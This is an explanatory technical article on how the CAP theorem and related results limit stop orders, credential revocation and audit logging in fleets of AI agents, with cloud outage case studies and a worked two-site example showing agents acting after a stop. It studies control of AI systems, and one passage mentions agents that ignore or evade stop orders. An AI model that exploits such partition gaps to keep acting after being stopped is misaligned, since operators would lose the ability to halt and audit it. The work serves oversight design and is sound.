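# The CAP Theorem Applied to Shutdown, Credential Revocation and Audit Logs in Fleets of AI Agents

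## A fleet of AI agents and the three things that must reach it

The CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, is a result in distributed computing about data that several machines share. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that if the network between the machines can lose messages, no design can guarantee both that every read returns the latest write and that every request gets an answer. Engineers mostly know the theorem from databases, but it also applies to AI agents, because a company that runs many agents controls them through shared data. When someone orders agents to stop or revokes a credential, the change has no effect until machines in other places read it. The agents' own records have to travel in the other direction.

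A fleet is many running copies of AI agents under one operator, spread over several machines or sites. Some of those machines occasionally lose contact with the rest and keep running. The guarantees the operator can still make during that time depend on how the agents act and where the data that governs them is stored.

### How a deployed agent acts

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, the harness, that runs the model in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness turns the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's response may contain a tool call, such as a request to run a command or search files. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it to the model again, until the model returns a final answer.

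The model only produces text, so it can affect the outside world only through tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. Looking up a customer's address and paying an invoice both count. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

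Most important tools require a credential, a secret key or signed token that shows on whose authority a request is made. A gateway, which is a checkpoint that admits or refuses each request, often sits in front of the tool. Surapani and colleagues want every call checked, because a broad grant at the start of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent should be allowed to take a particular action an hour later. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the agent's code executes, and the credentials never enter the sandbox.

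An operator can therefore stop an agent in two places without the model's cooperation. The harness can end the loop, and the gateway can reject the agent's calls. But both are programs running on particular machines, so neither can act on an order that has not reached it.

One user's request can also start several agents. An orchestrator agent splits the task and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which may hold their own credentials and memories. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a message can wait in a queue after the person who approved it has withdrawn the approval. They add that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the service executing the request can cancel it. If the connection times out, the operator may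 not know whether a purchase or payment went through.

### Why every site keeps its own copy

The simplest way to control all this would be to keep the current permissions on a single server that every gateway checks before every call. No gateway would act on outdated permissions. But each call would wait for a round trip to that server, the server would have to handle the whole fleet's checks, and the fleet would stop whenever it couldn't reach the server.

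The load alone can bring a service down. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 29 September 2026 that hit the company's OpenAI and agent services in its Sweden Central region. Those services look up account information in a shared backend, and internal services keep local copies of the answers to reduce the load on it. A routine deployment at peak hours cleared one service's copies, and two further defects sent most lookups straight to the backend. Its traffic rose to about 20 times the normal level, and customers had failed or slow requests for almost six hours. The missing copies helped start the outage, but Microsoft attributes most of its length to a badly designed health check that kept restarting machines that were only overloaded.

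Cloud companies have accordingly built permission systems out of copies. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, splits its permission service in two. Customers make changes through a control plane, the part of a system that configures the rest, and for all commercial regions there is one such control plane, in Northern Virginia. The checks themselves happen in a data plane, the part that does the everyday work. Every region has a complete data plane of its own, in essence a read-only replica of the settings in Virginia. (A replica is a machine that holds its own copy of shared data.)

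When regions lose contact with one another, according to AWS, long-term access keys keep working in a region indefinitely, and customers can get new temporary credentials from the region's own endpoint for at least 24 hours. But customers may be unable to add, change or remove permissions, and changes they made shortly before the regions lost contact may not show. AWS's customer guidance, *Appendix A*, therefore advises against relying on the control plane in an emergency. An emergency administrator account, for example, should be created in advance, with its permissions already attached and its password in a vault.

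This design is clearly right for a company that wants its website to stay up, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to revoke an agent's permissions, because they still work during the break, when it may not be possible to withdraw them.

A second, smaller incident in Microsoft's history shows the same trade-off. On 30 September 2026, some of the gateways that connect customers' own networks to Azure restarted and could not fetch their settings from an overloaded control plane. These gateways route traffic and do not check agents' requests, but they also depend on settings from elsewhere. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they fell back on the last working settings in local storage, and connections returned. This worked well for routes, but if the stored file had held permissions, the same fallback would have restored every credential that the operator had withdrawn since the last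 save.

Logs stay local for similar reasons. Anthropic's service records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log, where new entries can be added but existing ones never change. A reader can reconstruct a whole run from it. If an agent had to wait for a distant server to confirm each entry before continuing, a broken link would halt the agent. Systems usually avoid this by writing each entry locally and sending it on later.

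### The stop order, the revocation and the log entry

A stop order has very few writers: a person at a console, or perhaps a monitoring program with the power to raise the alarm. Every harness and gateway in the fleet has to read it before every call, although it rarely changes. The order can be narrow or wide. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. The same article notes that there is no single off switch, because capable systems run across many computers. The operator wants to be able to say later that nothing acted after the stop.

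A revocation withdraws a credential before it expires. It applies to a key and does not stop the agent itself. A security team writes the revocation, often because the key has leaked, and every service that accepts the key must read it, including any services that belong to other companies. A revocation is harder to deliver than a stop order in one respect, because a thief with a copy of the key is not using a harness that the operator controls, so only the services can refuse the key. The operator hopes to be able to say "this credential opens nothing".

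Log entries travel in the opposite direction. Every harness and gateway writes them continuously, but few people read them: an engineer investigating a fault, an auditor, possibly a regulator, sometimes months later. These readers want assurance that the record is complete, which is hard to confirm because an auditor can check every entry in it and still not know whether some machine holds others that it has not sent.

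All three sentences are about the whole fleet, so if a single site is unreachable, the operator has no grounds for asserting any of them, even if nothing went wrong there.

### Partitions, crashes and agents that ignore orders

A partition is a network failure in which messages between two groups of machines get lost while each group keeps running. One occurred in the West US region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, in California, on 23 July 2026. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) discusses Microsoft's review of the incident. Technicians were about to repair one optical device, but a software defect widened the job to all the optical devices that carried traffic out of a data centre. An automatic safety check examined each device separately and found each one safe to switch out, but it was not designed for a request that covered all of them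 together. At 14:44 UTC the data centre lost its routes to the outside network.

Inside the region, work went on. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft’s Californian outage*, reports that services running entirely within West US were unaffected, while any traffic in or out was. Barua (2026), in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, gives the times: Microsoft finished rolling back the change at 18:26 and declared all services recovered at 19:41. The cut itself therefore lasted up to 3 hours and 42 minutes. An agent in West US that had its model and its tools in the same region, and made one call a second, could have made more than 13,000 calls in that time with no operator outside able to reach it. (None of the accounts mentions such an agent. The arithmetic only shows the scale.)

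Two details of the review also apply to stop orders. The physical links and routing connections still looked healthy, so the engineers could not see the cause at first. Microsoft's automated rollback system detected the failure and tried several times to undo it, but failed because it depended on the connection that had been lost. A stop order sent over the ordinary network has the same weakness.

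A partition can easily look like a crash from outside. MongoDB's *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026), the database company's status notice for that day, warned customers of nodes "appearing down", though according to Barua's account they were not. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an earlier event that was a real crash. On 29 May 2026 lightning cut the mains supply to data centres in another region, West US 2. The generators took over as planned, but parts of the cooling system locked themselves off, and as the temperature rose, protective systems shut machines down. In both events, a customer elsewhere would have received no response. A machine without power makes no tool calls, however, so a crash has the same effect as a stop order, provided that the machine reads the current order before it resumes. A crash may be worse for the log than a partition,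 since entries that existed only in the machine's memory are lost.

A service failure can affect control of running machines in much the same way as a network split. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how, on the night of 19 to 20 October 2025, a timing error between two automated programs emptied the internet address record of DynamoDB, a central database service, in Northern Virginia. No cable or route had failed, but the system that manages the physical servers needed DynamoDB for its regular check-ins with them, and its time-limited claims on the servers began to run out. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but new ones would not start. A server whose claim had lapsed needed a new claim before any further change of state on its virtual machines could go through, so those machines kept working while the controls over them did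 not respond.

(Cloud engineers also call a slice of a database a partition. Microsoft's review of a control-plane outage in its East US region on 24 April 2026 uses the word that way, and no network split caused that outage.)

An agent that receives the order and ignores it is a separate problem. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The CAP theorem does not address that question because it assumes that every machine follows its program. The two problems also need different remedies, since a more reliable network does not make an agent obey, and even a perfectly obedient agent cannot follow an order that a broken link keeps from reaching it. A strict gateway helps against disobedience, but it must also receive the order.

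### Two sites and ten minutes

Suppose a fleet has 100 agents, with 60 at site A, where the operator's console is, and 40 at site B. Each agent makes one tool call a second. Each site has its own gateway, its own log, and its own copies of the stop order and the list of revoked credentials. A single link between the sites keeps the copies synchronized. The models and tools that B's agents use are all at B, so those agents can work normally without the link.

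At 12:00:00 the link fails. At 12:01:00 the operator orders the whole fleet to stop. At 12:10:00 the link returns.

If we ignore the fraction of a second that an order needs to cross site A, the 60 agents there make 3,600 calls between the failure and the order, and then stop. At site B the local copy still permits work. If B's gateway keeps admitting requests based on that copy, B's agents make 2,400 calls in the first minute and another 21,600 between the order and the return of the link. When the operator gives the order, the fleet has made 6,000 calls since the failure, but the console can show only 3,600 of them. By 12:10:00 site B holds 24,000 log entries that A has never received. A revocation entered at 12:01:00 would also not reach B until the link returned, so B's gateway would accept the withdrawn credential for nine more minutes.

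B's gateway could instead refuse every call from the moment it loses contact with A. This would prevent all 21,600 late calls, but it would also block the 2,400 calls of the first minute, which nobody objected to. If the link failed on a day when no one had ordered a stop, site B would needlessly stand idle for ten minutes.

If B's machines had lost power at 12:00:00, there would have been no calls at B, but the console at A would have looked the same as it does in a partition. If the link had held and B's agents had ignored the order, the operator would have noticed within seconds, because B's entries would have kept arriving at A at 40 a second.

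## What Gilbert and Lynch proved

In the ten-minute example, site B's gateway either admitted too many calls or refused too many. Gilbert and Lynch proved that no program can avoid both faults, given exact definitions of "consistent" and "available". Most of the later arguments about their theorem concern those definitions.

### From a slide to a definition

On 19 July 2000 Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the search company Inktomi, told a conference on distributed computing that a system with shared data can have at most two of three properties: consistency, availability and tolerance to network partitions. Brewer's slides, *Towards Robust Distributed Systems* (2000), already use the heading "The CAP Theorem", but they contain examples and no proof. In the abstract of the talk, Brewer more modestly described its ideas as "not (yet) provable principles". In the examples,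 a database on a single site gives up partition tolerance, web caches give up consistency, and majority voting gives up availability because the smaller side of a split has to stop.

Two years later Gilbert and Lynch, then at MIT, proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. To do so, they first had to define consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

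Gilbert and Lynch defined consistency as atomicity, also known as linearizability. An object is atomic if all operations on it appear to happen in a single order, each at one instant, as though one machine handled the requests one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must therefore return the value of that write or of a later one. A read that overlaps a write may return the old value or the new one, but once any read has returned the new value, no later read may return the old one.

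Availability means that every request that reaches a working machine must get a response. Gilbert and Lynch set no time limit, which makes the requirement weak in one way, but it has to hold however badly the network fails, which makes it strong in another. (Brewer had asked only that almost all requests get a response. Gilbert and Lynch require all of them for simplicity, and note that the looser wording would not change the result.)

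Partition tolerance means that both guarantees must hold even if the network loses arbitrarily many messages. A single lost message counts as a partition that lasts an instant.

The first theorem also assumes an asynchronous network, in which machines have no clocks and a message can take any length of time. A machine can therefore act only on the messages it has received and its own calculations.

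### Why "pick two of three" misleads

Partition tolerance is a different sort of thing from consistency and availability, though people often shorten the result to "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two", which makes all three sound like options. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), Gilbert and Lynch described partition tolerance as a statement about the underlying system, namely that communication among the servers is unreliable. An operator who "gives up" partition tolerance is assuming that the network will never split. If it does split, requests still arrive and the machines have to do something with them.

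In their 2002 paper, Gilbert and Lynch give an example of a system that is atomic and tolerates partitions: one central machine holds the value, and every other machine forwards requests to it and waits for the reply. Their example of a system that is atomic and available is the same program on a network that does not partition. Which pair of properties the system has therefore depends on whether the network is partitioned, not on a choice by the designer.

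A system can also have two of the three properties and be useless. One that ignores all requests is consistent because it never gives a wrong answer, and one that always returns the initial value is available because it always responds. Kleppmann (2015) points out in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* that, in one usage of the labels, a database that fails catastrophically in a partition counts as "available", while a database that keeps working on the larger side of the partition does not.

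During a partition, a service that answers every request on both sides cannot guarantee that all its answers are current.

### One write and one read

Gilbert and Lynch's Theorem 1 is that, in an asynchronous network, no algorithm can implement a read/write object that guarantees both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which the network loses messages. An execution is one complete run of the system, and it is fair if every machine that has something to do eventually gets to do it.

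The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Divide the machines into two groups, G1 and G2, with at least one machine in each. The network loses every message between them. The object starts with the value v0.
2. In the first run, α1, a client in G1 writes a new value, v1. Nobody makes any other request. By availability, the write finishes.
3. In the second run, α2, nobody writes anything. A client in G2 reads the object. By availability the read returns a value, and the value has to be v0, since there has been no write.
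4. Now let a third run, α, begin with α1 and continue with α2. The machines in G2 receive exactly what they received in α2, which is one read request and no messages from G1. They therefore do the same thing, and the read returns v0.
5. But in α the write of v1 had finished before the read began, so atomicity requires the read to return v1. The algorithm has given a wrong answer, and this contradicts the assumption.

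The answer v0 is the only correct one in α2 but is wrong in another run, and nothing inside G2 differs between the two runs. Faster machines or better software on either side would not change this.

The 2012 paper gives a shorter version of the proof. One server is cut off from all the others. In one case it has confirmed a write of v1, and in the other a write of v2. A second server receives a read request but cannot distinguish the two cases, however long it waits. It must either risk returning the wrong value or never respond.

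Gilbert and Lynch use this version to relate the theorem to a broader set of results. Consistency is a safety property, a guarantee that nothing bad ever happens, because it forbids wrong answers. Availability is a liveness property, a guarantee that something good eventually happens, in this case a response. Many results in distributed computing show that an unreliable system cannot guarantee both kinds of property at once, and CAP is one of the simplest. Getting all the servers to agree on one decision is provably harder than maintaining a single register, so a partition rules out that agreement too.

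Some services escape because the right answer never depends on what happened elsewhere. Gilbert and Lynch's example is a service that returns π to 100 decimal places. A fixed rule in every gateway, such as "never delete the production database", is similar: each gateway can apply it alone, for as long as nobody needs to change it. (*Complete CALM* (2026) gives a general test for which services escape.)

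### What clocks change

Without clocks, a design that guarantees availability cannot even confine its consistency errors to partitions. Corollary 1.1 states that no algorithm in an asynchronous network can guarantee both availability in all fair executions and atomic consistency in those that lose no messages.

If an algorithm did guarantee this, Theorem 1 would still imply a run in which it gives a wrong answer. We can stop that run immediately after the wrong answer and then let every missing message arrive. The network has then only delayed messages, not lost any, but the answer is still wrong because later messages cannot undo it. In the fleet, this happens when B's gateway waits a while and then lets a payment through just before the stop order reaches site B.

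Real machines do have clocks, so Gilbert and Lynch repeat the analysis for a partially synchronous network. All clocks run at the same rate but may show different times. Every message arrives within a known time, t_msg, or not at all, and a machine processes each message within a known time, t_local. Theorem 2 states that availability and atomic consistency remain incompatible when the network can lose messages.

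With clocks, the machines in G2 could behave differently depending on how much time has passed, so placing α2 after α1 no longer works. Gilbert and Lynch therefore start the second run with a quiet interval at least as long as α1, and only then let the client read. They then overlay the two runs in time. The write finishes in G1 during the quiet interval, the clocks in G2 show the same readings with or without the write, and the read again returns v0.

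Clocks do remove the corollary. A machine that asks the central machine for the current value can wait for 2 × t_msg + t_local, enough for a message there, the processing, and a message back. If t_msg is 200 milliseconds and t_local is 50, that makes 450 milliseconds. If no reply has come by then, the network has lost a message, and the machine can fall back on its local copy. Wrong answers now occur only when the network loses messages. (Gilbert and Lynch also define a weaker guarantee, Delayed-t consistency, which limits how long old values can survive after messages get through again.)

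So B's gateway can use a clock to establish that it is cut off, but not whether anyone at A has ordered a stop. Even detecting the cutoff depends on the strong assumption that packet delays have a limit, and Kleppmann notes that many networks, including the internet, have no such limit. On those networks, a timeout doesn't prove that the gateway is cut off, because a slow link can also trigger it.

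### A register that holds "run" or "stop"

In the earlier fleet example, the object is the stop order, and its initial value is "run". G1 is site A, G2 is site B, and the link between them fails at 12:00. In one case, the operator writes "stop" at 12:01 and the console confirms it, while in the other, nobody issues an order. In both cases, an agent at B asks to make a payment at 12:02, and B's gateway reads the stop order before allowing or refusing it.

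If nobody ordered a stop, the only correct value is "run". B's gateway has received the same messages in both cases, so if it returns a value at all, it returns "run" in both. That value is wrong in the case where the console had reported the stop a minute earlier.

Something has to give way, and there are three candidates.

The first is the writer's confirmation. The console shows "pending" until B acknowledges the order at 12:10. Until then, B's gateway may read "run" without breaking consistency, since the write has not finished. But once a gateway at A has read "stop", atomicity requires every later read to return "stop", including those at B. A's agents must therefore also keep working until B acknowledges. An operator who wants A to halt at once needs a separate stop order for A, held only on A's machines.

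Alternatively, the system can leave the reader without an answer while the link is down. B's gateway then waits for the link to return before it decides anything. No agent at B acts after the stop, but B is idle whenever the link is down, even if no stop has been issued.

The last option is to give up the correctness of the answer. The console and B's gateway both respond immediately, but the gateway answers from its own copy, which is wrong for nine minutes.

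B's agents make the same 21,600 calls after the order whether the console waits for B or B's gateway relies on an old copy. For a stop order, though, showing "pending" during a delay is clearly better than falsely showing "stopped". An operator who sees "pending" knows that 40 agents may still be working and can telephone the site, while one who sees "stopped" has no reason to do so.

In practice, a gateway at B would probably reply "denied" rather than leave the agent waiting. Engineers call refusing an action when current authority cannot be checked "failing closed", and permitting it "failing open". The agent gets a response, but the gateway's own read of the stop order is still unanswered. If the designer makes that read return "stop" whenever the link is down, it always gets an answer, but the answer is false when nobody has ordered a stop. Most people would prefer that error to missing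 a real stop order. Under the theorem, both errors equally violate atomicity, which does not measure how much harm a wrong value does.

### What the theorem leaves open

The 2002 definition of availability sets no time limit, so the theorem doesn't cover response times. A gateway that replies after a week still counts as available. Gilbert and Lynch acknowledge that in most real systems a sufficiently late response is as bad as none.

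The theorem also doesn't involve probability. The proof constructs one bad run, which is enough to refute a guarantee. The theorem therefore applies equally to a link that fails for ten minutes a year, and so works 99.998% of the time, and to one that fails every hour. How far an operator should go to avoid the bad run depends on the particular network and what its agents can do.

The theorem covers only one form of consistency, and a strong one. The proof relies on real time, since returning v0 is wrong only because the write finished before the read began. In *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)*, Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025) show that dropping the real-time requirement does not help much. They prove the impossibility for sequential consistency, which requires only that all operations fit into a single sequence that preserves the order at each site. However,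 they use a stricter definition of availability, in which every replica must answer without waiting for any message.

Their argument applies easily to a fleet. Site A writes "stop" and then reads whether B has begun a batch of payments. At the same time, B records that it has begun and then reads the stop order. If neither site waits for the other, A finds no payments under way and B finds no stop order. No sequence of the four operations gives that result, because the site that writes second reads after both writes and would see the other site's write.

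Allowing reads to be slightly out of date fails as well, if the allowance has a fixed limit. If a read may miss only a set number of the latest writes to an object, the other site can exceed that number during a partition. Causal consistency, in which an effect never becomes visible before its cause, can stay available. Attiya and colleagues showed more generally that a form of consistency permits an always-available system exactly when it never requires a tie-breaking order among operations that happened independently. Causal consistency helps a designer somewhat, but not with the stop order itself, because B's gateway may keep reading "run" for as long as it receives no update.

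The theorem does not cover malicious machines either, for the same reason that it does not cover agents that ignore an order. Gilbert and Lynch write that a denial-of-service attack cannot simply be modelled as a partition, and that hacked servers require a somewhat different understanding of the trade-off. A guarantee that is impossible when all the machines are honest is still impossible when some are malicious.

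### Kleppmann's objections

Kleppmann accepts that one can prove a theorem here, but finds the 2002 definitions a poor match for real systems.

One complaint is that availability applies only to machines that have not failed, so an algorithm can satisfy it by crashing machines on purpose. If B's gateway shut itself down on losing contact with A, it would not be required to respond, and the fleet would count as both consistent and available even though site B did nothing. Kleppmann agrees that this is not what anyone meant by CAP, but the definition's wording allows it.

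A more serious complaint is that if every partition ends and a response may take any finite time, a machine can just wait. In the ten-minute example, B's gateway could hold the request from 12:02 until 12:10, read "stop", and refuse the payment. That answer is correct, and the 2002 definition of availability allows the delay. Kleppmann concludes that Theorem 1 is valid only if partitions can last forever. But no updates cross a permanent partition, so even eventual consistency, the much weaker promise that all copies agree in the end, would be impossible. Read this way, the theorem does not separate strong consistency from weak.

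Kleppmann's own version does separate linearizability from eventual consistency. It covers only runs in which every message eventually arrives, though perhaps very late. A register that always responds cannot be linearizable in all such runs, which is essentially Corollary 1.1 again, but it can be eventually consistent in them. Kleppmann considers this the key result of CAP, but also "not a very interesting or insightful result".

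The objection about endless partitions is correct, but it matters less once requests have a deadline. If the machines have clocks and every operation must finish within T seconds, a write that starts as the link fails finishes by T, and a read that starts at T finishes by 2T. The argument of Theorem 2 therefore works for any break longer than 2T. If gateways must answer within one second, a three-second break is long enough. Gilbert and Lynch did not assume a deadline, but any operator whose agents do useful work has one.

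In place of CAP, Kleppmann proposes to ask how sensitive each operation is to network delay. A partition is then a very long delay, and the question is which operations have to wait it out. Earlier results, which Kleppmann collects, give the best that any algorithm can achieve:

| Form of consistency | Time to write | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | grows with network delay | grows with network delay |
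| Sequential consistency | grows with network delay | independent of it |
| Causal consistency | independent of it | independent of it |

Under sequential consistency, the designer can swap the read and write times, because the two only need to add up to at least the network delay. Under linearizability, a check at site B that normally takes milliseconds could take ten minutes.

This is more useful than the theorem to someone designing a gateway. Operators write stop orders rarely, while gateways read them before every call, so slow writes and fast reads seem a good fit. Sequential consistency ignores real time, though, so B's gateway may still read "run" after the console has shown "stopped". Kleppmann also cites Daniel Abadi's PACELC, a refinement of CAP, for the point that consistency adds delay even when no link has failed. But if the delay is very long, an agent that must act now faces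 the same choice as before.

### Writes that need both sides

Paul Borrill of the company Daedaelus, who is developing a network link called Open Atomic Ethernet, attacks the CAP proof differently. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (Borrill, 2026) argues that the proof depends on a questionable building block, a write that one machine can make alone. Borrill would replace it with a transaction between two machines that completes for both or for neither. During a partition such a write does not happen, so both machines keep their earlier value and agree with each other. Each can continue with transactions on its own side. Borrill concludes that the system keeps both consistency and availability, and the trade-off "dissolves".

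At 12:01 the operator tries to write "stop", but the write needs B, which is out of reach. Both sites therefore keep the earlier value, "run", and hold the same value throughout. If one order covers the whole fleet, the 60 agents at A and the 40 at B keep running and make 54,000 calls between 12:01 and 12:10. The operator could stop the agents at A with a transaction that involves only A's machines, but that would be a different order, covering only A.

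If the console waits for as long as the link is down, the fleet-wide write is not available under the 2002 definition, because in a partition that never ends the request never gets a response. Borrill's *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part V* (2026) describes this kind of waiting, in which the transaction stays "tentative" until the partition heals or the exchange finds another path, for instance through a third machine connected to both sites. Another path is useful, but if one exists, the two sites were not fully partitioned.

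The console could also report at once that the write failed. That is a response of a sort, and the formal definition in the 2002 paper does not mention errors. But Gilbert and Lynch introduce availability with the words "Every request should succeed and receive a response". In *Minimalistic System Modelling* (2024), Galmiche, Lang and Pym prove a more general CAP theorem and recover Gilbert and Lynch's from it. Their informal definition of availability explicitly excludes an "error" response. If errors counted, availability would mean nothing, because a service that answered every request with "error" would be perfectly consistent and always available.

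A write that cannot complete is therefore unavailable. Borrill's design gives up confirming the write to the writer, as does the centralized design in Gilbert and Lynch's 2002 paper when the central machine is out of reach. The transactions that continue on each side of the partition are separate requests, so their success does not make the blocked write succeed.

The proof requires only that nothing done in G1 during the partition affects G2, so the broader claim that it depends on one-way messages is also wrong. If the link carries two-sided exchanges and none of them completes, the requirement is still met, and the read in G2 still cannot reflect a write in G1. The new building block prevents the write from finishing alone, which is a decision about which guarantee to drop.

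In the first of these papers, Borrill accepts that CAP is a valid theorem about systems that communicate by messages. Borrill (2026) goes further in the October revision of *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet*, writing that "CAP is not defeated" and that a service must still choose between consistency and availability under a hard partition, meaning a lasting physical separation or complete loss of paths. Borrill still claims that the new link would help with soft partitions, which are short local faults that software mistakes for a split because it relies on timeouts. The link would detect most of these faults and route around them within hundreds of nanoseconds, before any application noticed.

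That is a claim about how often partitions occur, which the theorem does not specify, and it could be valuable if it holds. It rests on four stated assumptions, including that both ends always agree on the outcome of an exchange, even when the link fails in only one direction. Borrill leaves the proof of that assumption to the link's specification and companion work. Even a perfect link would not have helped in the West US outage of July 2026, because the outage left the data centre no other path to switch to.

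## Which operations need agreement between replicas

The 2002 theorem concerns a single register. Each write to a register replaces the old value, so a replica that has missed a write returns a value that is no longer correct. Fleets also spend much of their computation on collecting records, counting events and looking for patterns, where a replica with old information may give an answer that is incomplete but still correct. Later work has turned this difference into a test that designers can apply to an operation before choosing a database or protocol.

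### An election with three voters

Joseph Hellerstein's *Complete CALM* explains the test with a small election. Three voters each cast at most one ballot, for a or b, and nobody can change a ballot afterwards. The result is the candidate with a majority, or "no winner yet". A string records the ballots received so far, with a blank for each missing one, so ab_ means the first voter chose a, the second chose b, and the third ballot has not arrived.

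Suppose two offices are counting three ballots and the line between them fails. An office that holds aa_ (two votes for candidate a and one ballot not yet seen) can announce that a has won, because the third ballot cannot overturn the majority. An office that holds ab_ can safely announce "no winner yet" if everyone treats that as provisional, because a later announcement of either winner would not contradict it. If the rules instead make "no winner" a final result that leads to a second round, the announcement is unsafe even with the same ballots, because the other office may already hold aba and have declared a the winner.

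To make this exact, the designer puts the inputs and the outputs in order. For inputs, i ≤ j means that j contains everything in i and possibly more. For outputs, o ≤ u means that u includes everything that o claims. An operation f with one output for each input is monotone if

i ≤ j implies f(i) ≤ f(j).

New information can then extend an earlier answer but never contradict it. If "no winner yet" is provisional, both "a has won" and "b has won" extend it, so the election is monotone. If it is final, none of the three possible results extends another, so the step from ab_ to aba contradicts the earlier answer.

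Before an office declares a final "no winner" at ab_, it must ensure that no third ballot will count, which it can do by closing the polls. Hellerstein calls such a step a commitment: an irrevocable decision that rules out a possible result and leaves no other result that includes it. Closing the polls at ab_ rules out a win for either a or b. The provisional announcement rules out neither, so it needs no commitment.

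A replica can sometimes make a commitment without coordination, that is, without waiting to hear from other replicas. If only one registrar can close the polls, that registrar can close them during a partition. If either of two registrars can close them, one could do so while the other accepts the last ballot, so they have to agree first. Giving each decision a single owner therefore avoids the need for agreement, but anyone cut off from the owner has to wait for the decision.

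### CALM, Complete CALM and Complete CAP

The test began as a conjecture called CALM, for "consistency as logical monotonicity", which Hellerstein presented in a 2010 lecture. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) gives the resulting theorem, that a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination exactly when it is monotone. Tom Ameloot and colleagues proved it for database queries. To separate coordination from the ordinary messages that carry data, they considered every way of spreading the data over the machines, including putting all of it on one. A program needs coordination if it must send messages under every one of these arrangements.

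In the CALM theorem, "consistently" refers to confluence, not linearizability. A program is confluent if its outcome does not depend on the order in which messages arrive. Li and Lee (2025) prove a version of CALM for replicated objects in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, but they disagree with this use of the word. They count confluence as part of what makes a program coordination-free, not as the definition of consistency. In their version, too, the dividing line is monotonicity.

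*Complete CALM* extends the result from database queries to any operation whose inputs and outputs have an order. It requires that replicas can always be reconciled: whatever they have answered so far, and whatever larger input later reaches them all, they can all adopt some state without taking back an answer. For an operation f with one output per input, this holds exactly when f is monotone, meaning that f(j) extends f(i) whenever i ≤ j. If f is monotone, all replicas can adopt f(j) once they have input j, because it extends every answer they gave with less information. If f is not monotone, then for some i ≤ j the answer f(j) does not extend f(i), so a replica that answered f(i) cannot agree with one that answered f(j) without taking back its answer.

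Many operations allow more than one correct output. Let P(i) be the set of outputs permitted at input i. Take any two permitted answers, o₁ in P(i₁) and o₂ in P(i₂), and any input j that contains both i₁ and i₂. The condition, which Hellerstein calls lifted monotonicity, is that

some u in P(j) satisfies o₁ ≤ u and o₂ ≤ u.

The Complete CALM theorem is that replicas can always be reconciled exactly when this condition holds.

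Suppose either of a fleet's two sites may assign an urgent job to any free agent, but only one agent may have the job. Site A picks agent 7 and site B picks agent 52. Each choice is permitted on its own, but no permitted output includes both, so the operation fails the test. Hellerstein contrasts a similar case with a tool that traces routes through a network. Two observers may report different routes, but the combined list is also a permitted report, so neither has to consult the other.

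Hellerstein finds three recurring ways to fail. An output may put events in an order that the input has not settled, choose among competing values, or exclude an input that has not yet arrived, as closing the polls excludes late votes.

Complete CAP applies the condition to partitions. Let E be the set of answers, each paired with its input, that replicas may actually give. Replicas can keep every answer in E available during a partition and still be reconciled afterwards if and only if any answers in E have a common extension in P(j) at every input j that contains their inputs. If two answers clash, a partition can leave one on each side. Both sides can answer because they remain available, but no later state can include both answers. If no answers clash, no replica has to wait. Hellerstein also proves that no protocol can provide both availability and later reconciliation for an operation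 that fails the condition.

Gilbert and Lynch's register fails the test, because once a write of "stop" has finished, site B's answer of "run" cannot be extended to any permitted answer. An operation that passes the test can be available, partition tolerant and confluent at the same time. This does not contradict the 2002 theorem, which is about linearizability, a different property from confluence.

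### "It has happened" and "it has not happened"

Suppose the link between the sites is down, and an engineer at site B wants to know whether any agent in the fleet has contacted a certain outside address. B's replica holds the records of its own 40 agents and whatever A sent before the break. If the address appears in those records, the answer is yes, whatever A's other records contain. Otherwise, one of A's 60 agents may still have contacted it, so the engineer cannot rule that out without checking every record in the fleet, including those B has not received.

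Hellerstein and Alvaro find the same asymmetry in two routine database jobs. A deadlock is a circle of transactions in which each waits for a lock that the next one holds. A machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, since more information can only reveal more circles. A garbage collector, by contrast, acts when its search finds nothing, because it frees memory that no chain of references reaches. A machine may see no such chain in its own part of the data while one runs through other machines, and freeing the memory would then destroy something in use.

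Power, Koutris and Hellerstein (2025), in *The Free Termination Property of Queries Over Time*, study when a machine can give a final answer even though more data may arrive. For yes/no questions about data that only accumulates, they prove that every true "yes" can become final without coordination exactly when the question is monotone. "Are there more than ten records?" is monotone, because eleven known records settle it. A question containing the word "not" can also be monotone. One counterexample settles that not every call used an approved tool, whereas confirming that every call did requires checking all the calls.

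Some questions mix the two. The answer to "Did someone assign this job, and has nobody cancelled it?" becomes a final no once a permanent cancellation arrives, but a yes can still change. If users can undo every update, no answer is ever final unless it is the same in every state. Power and colleagues call this the "inverse curse", and it also affects a stop order that someone may later lift.

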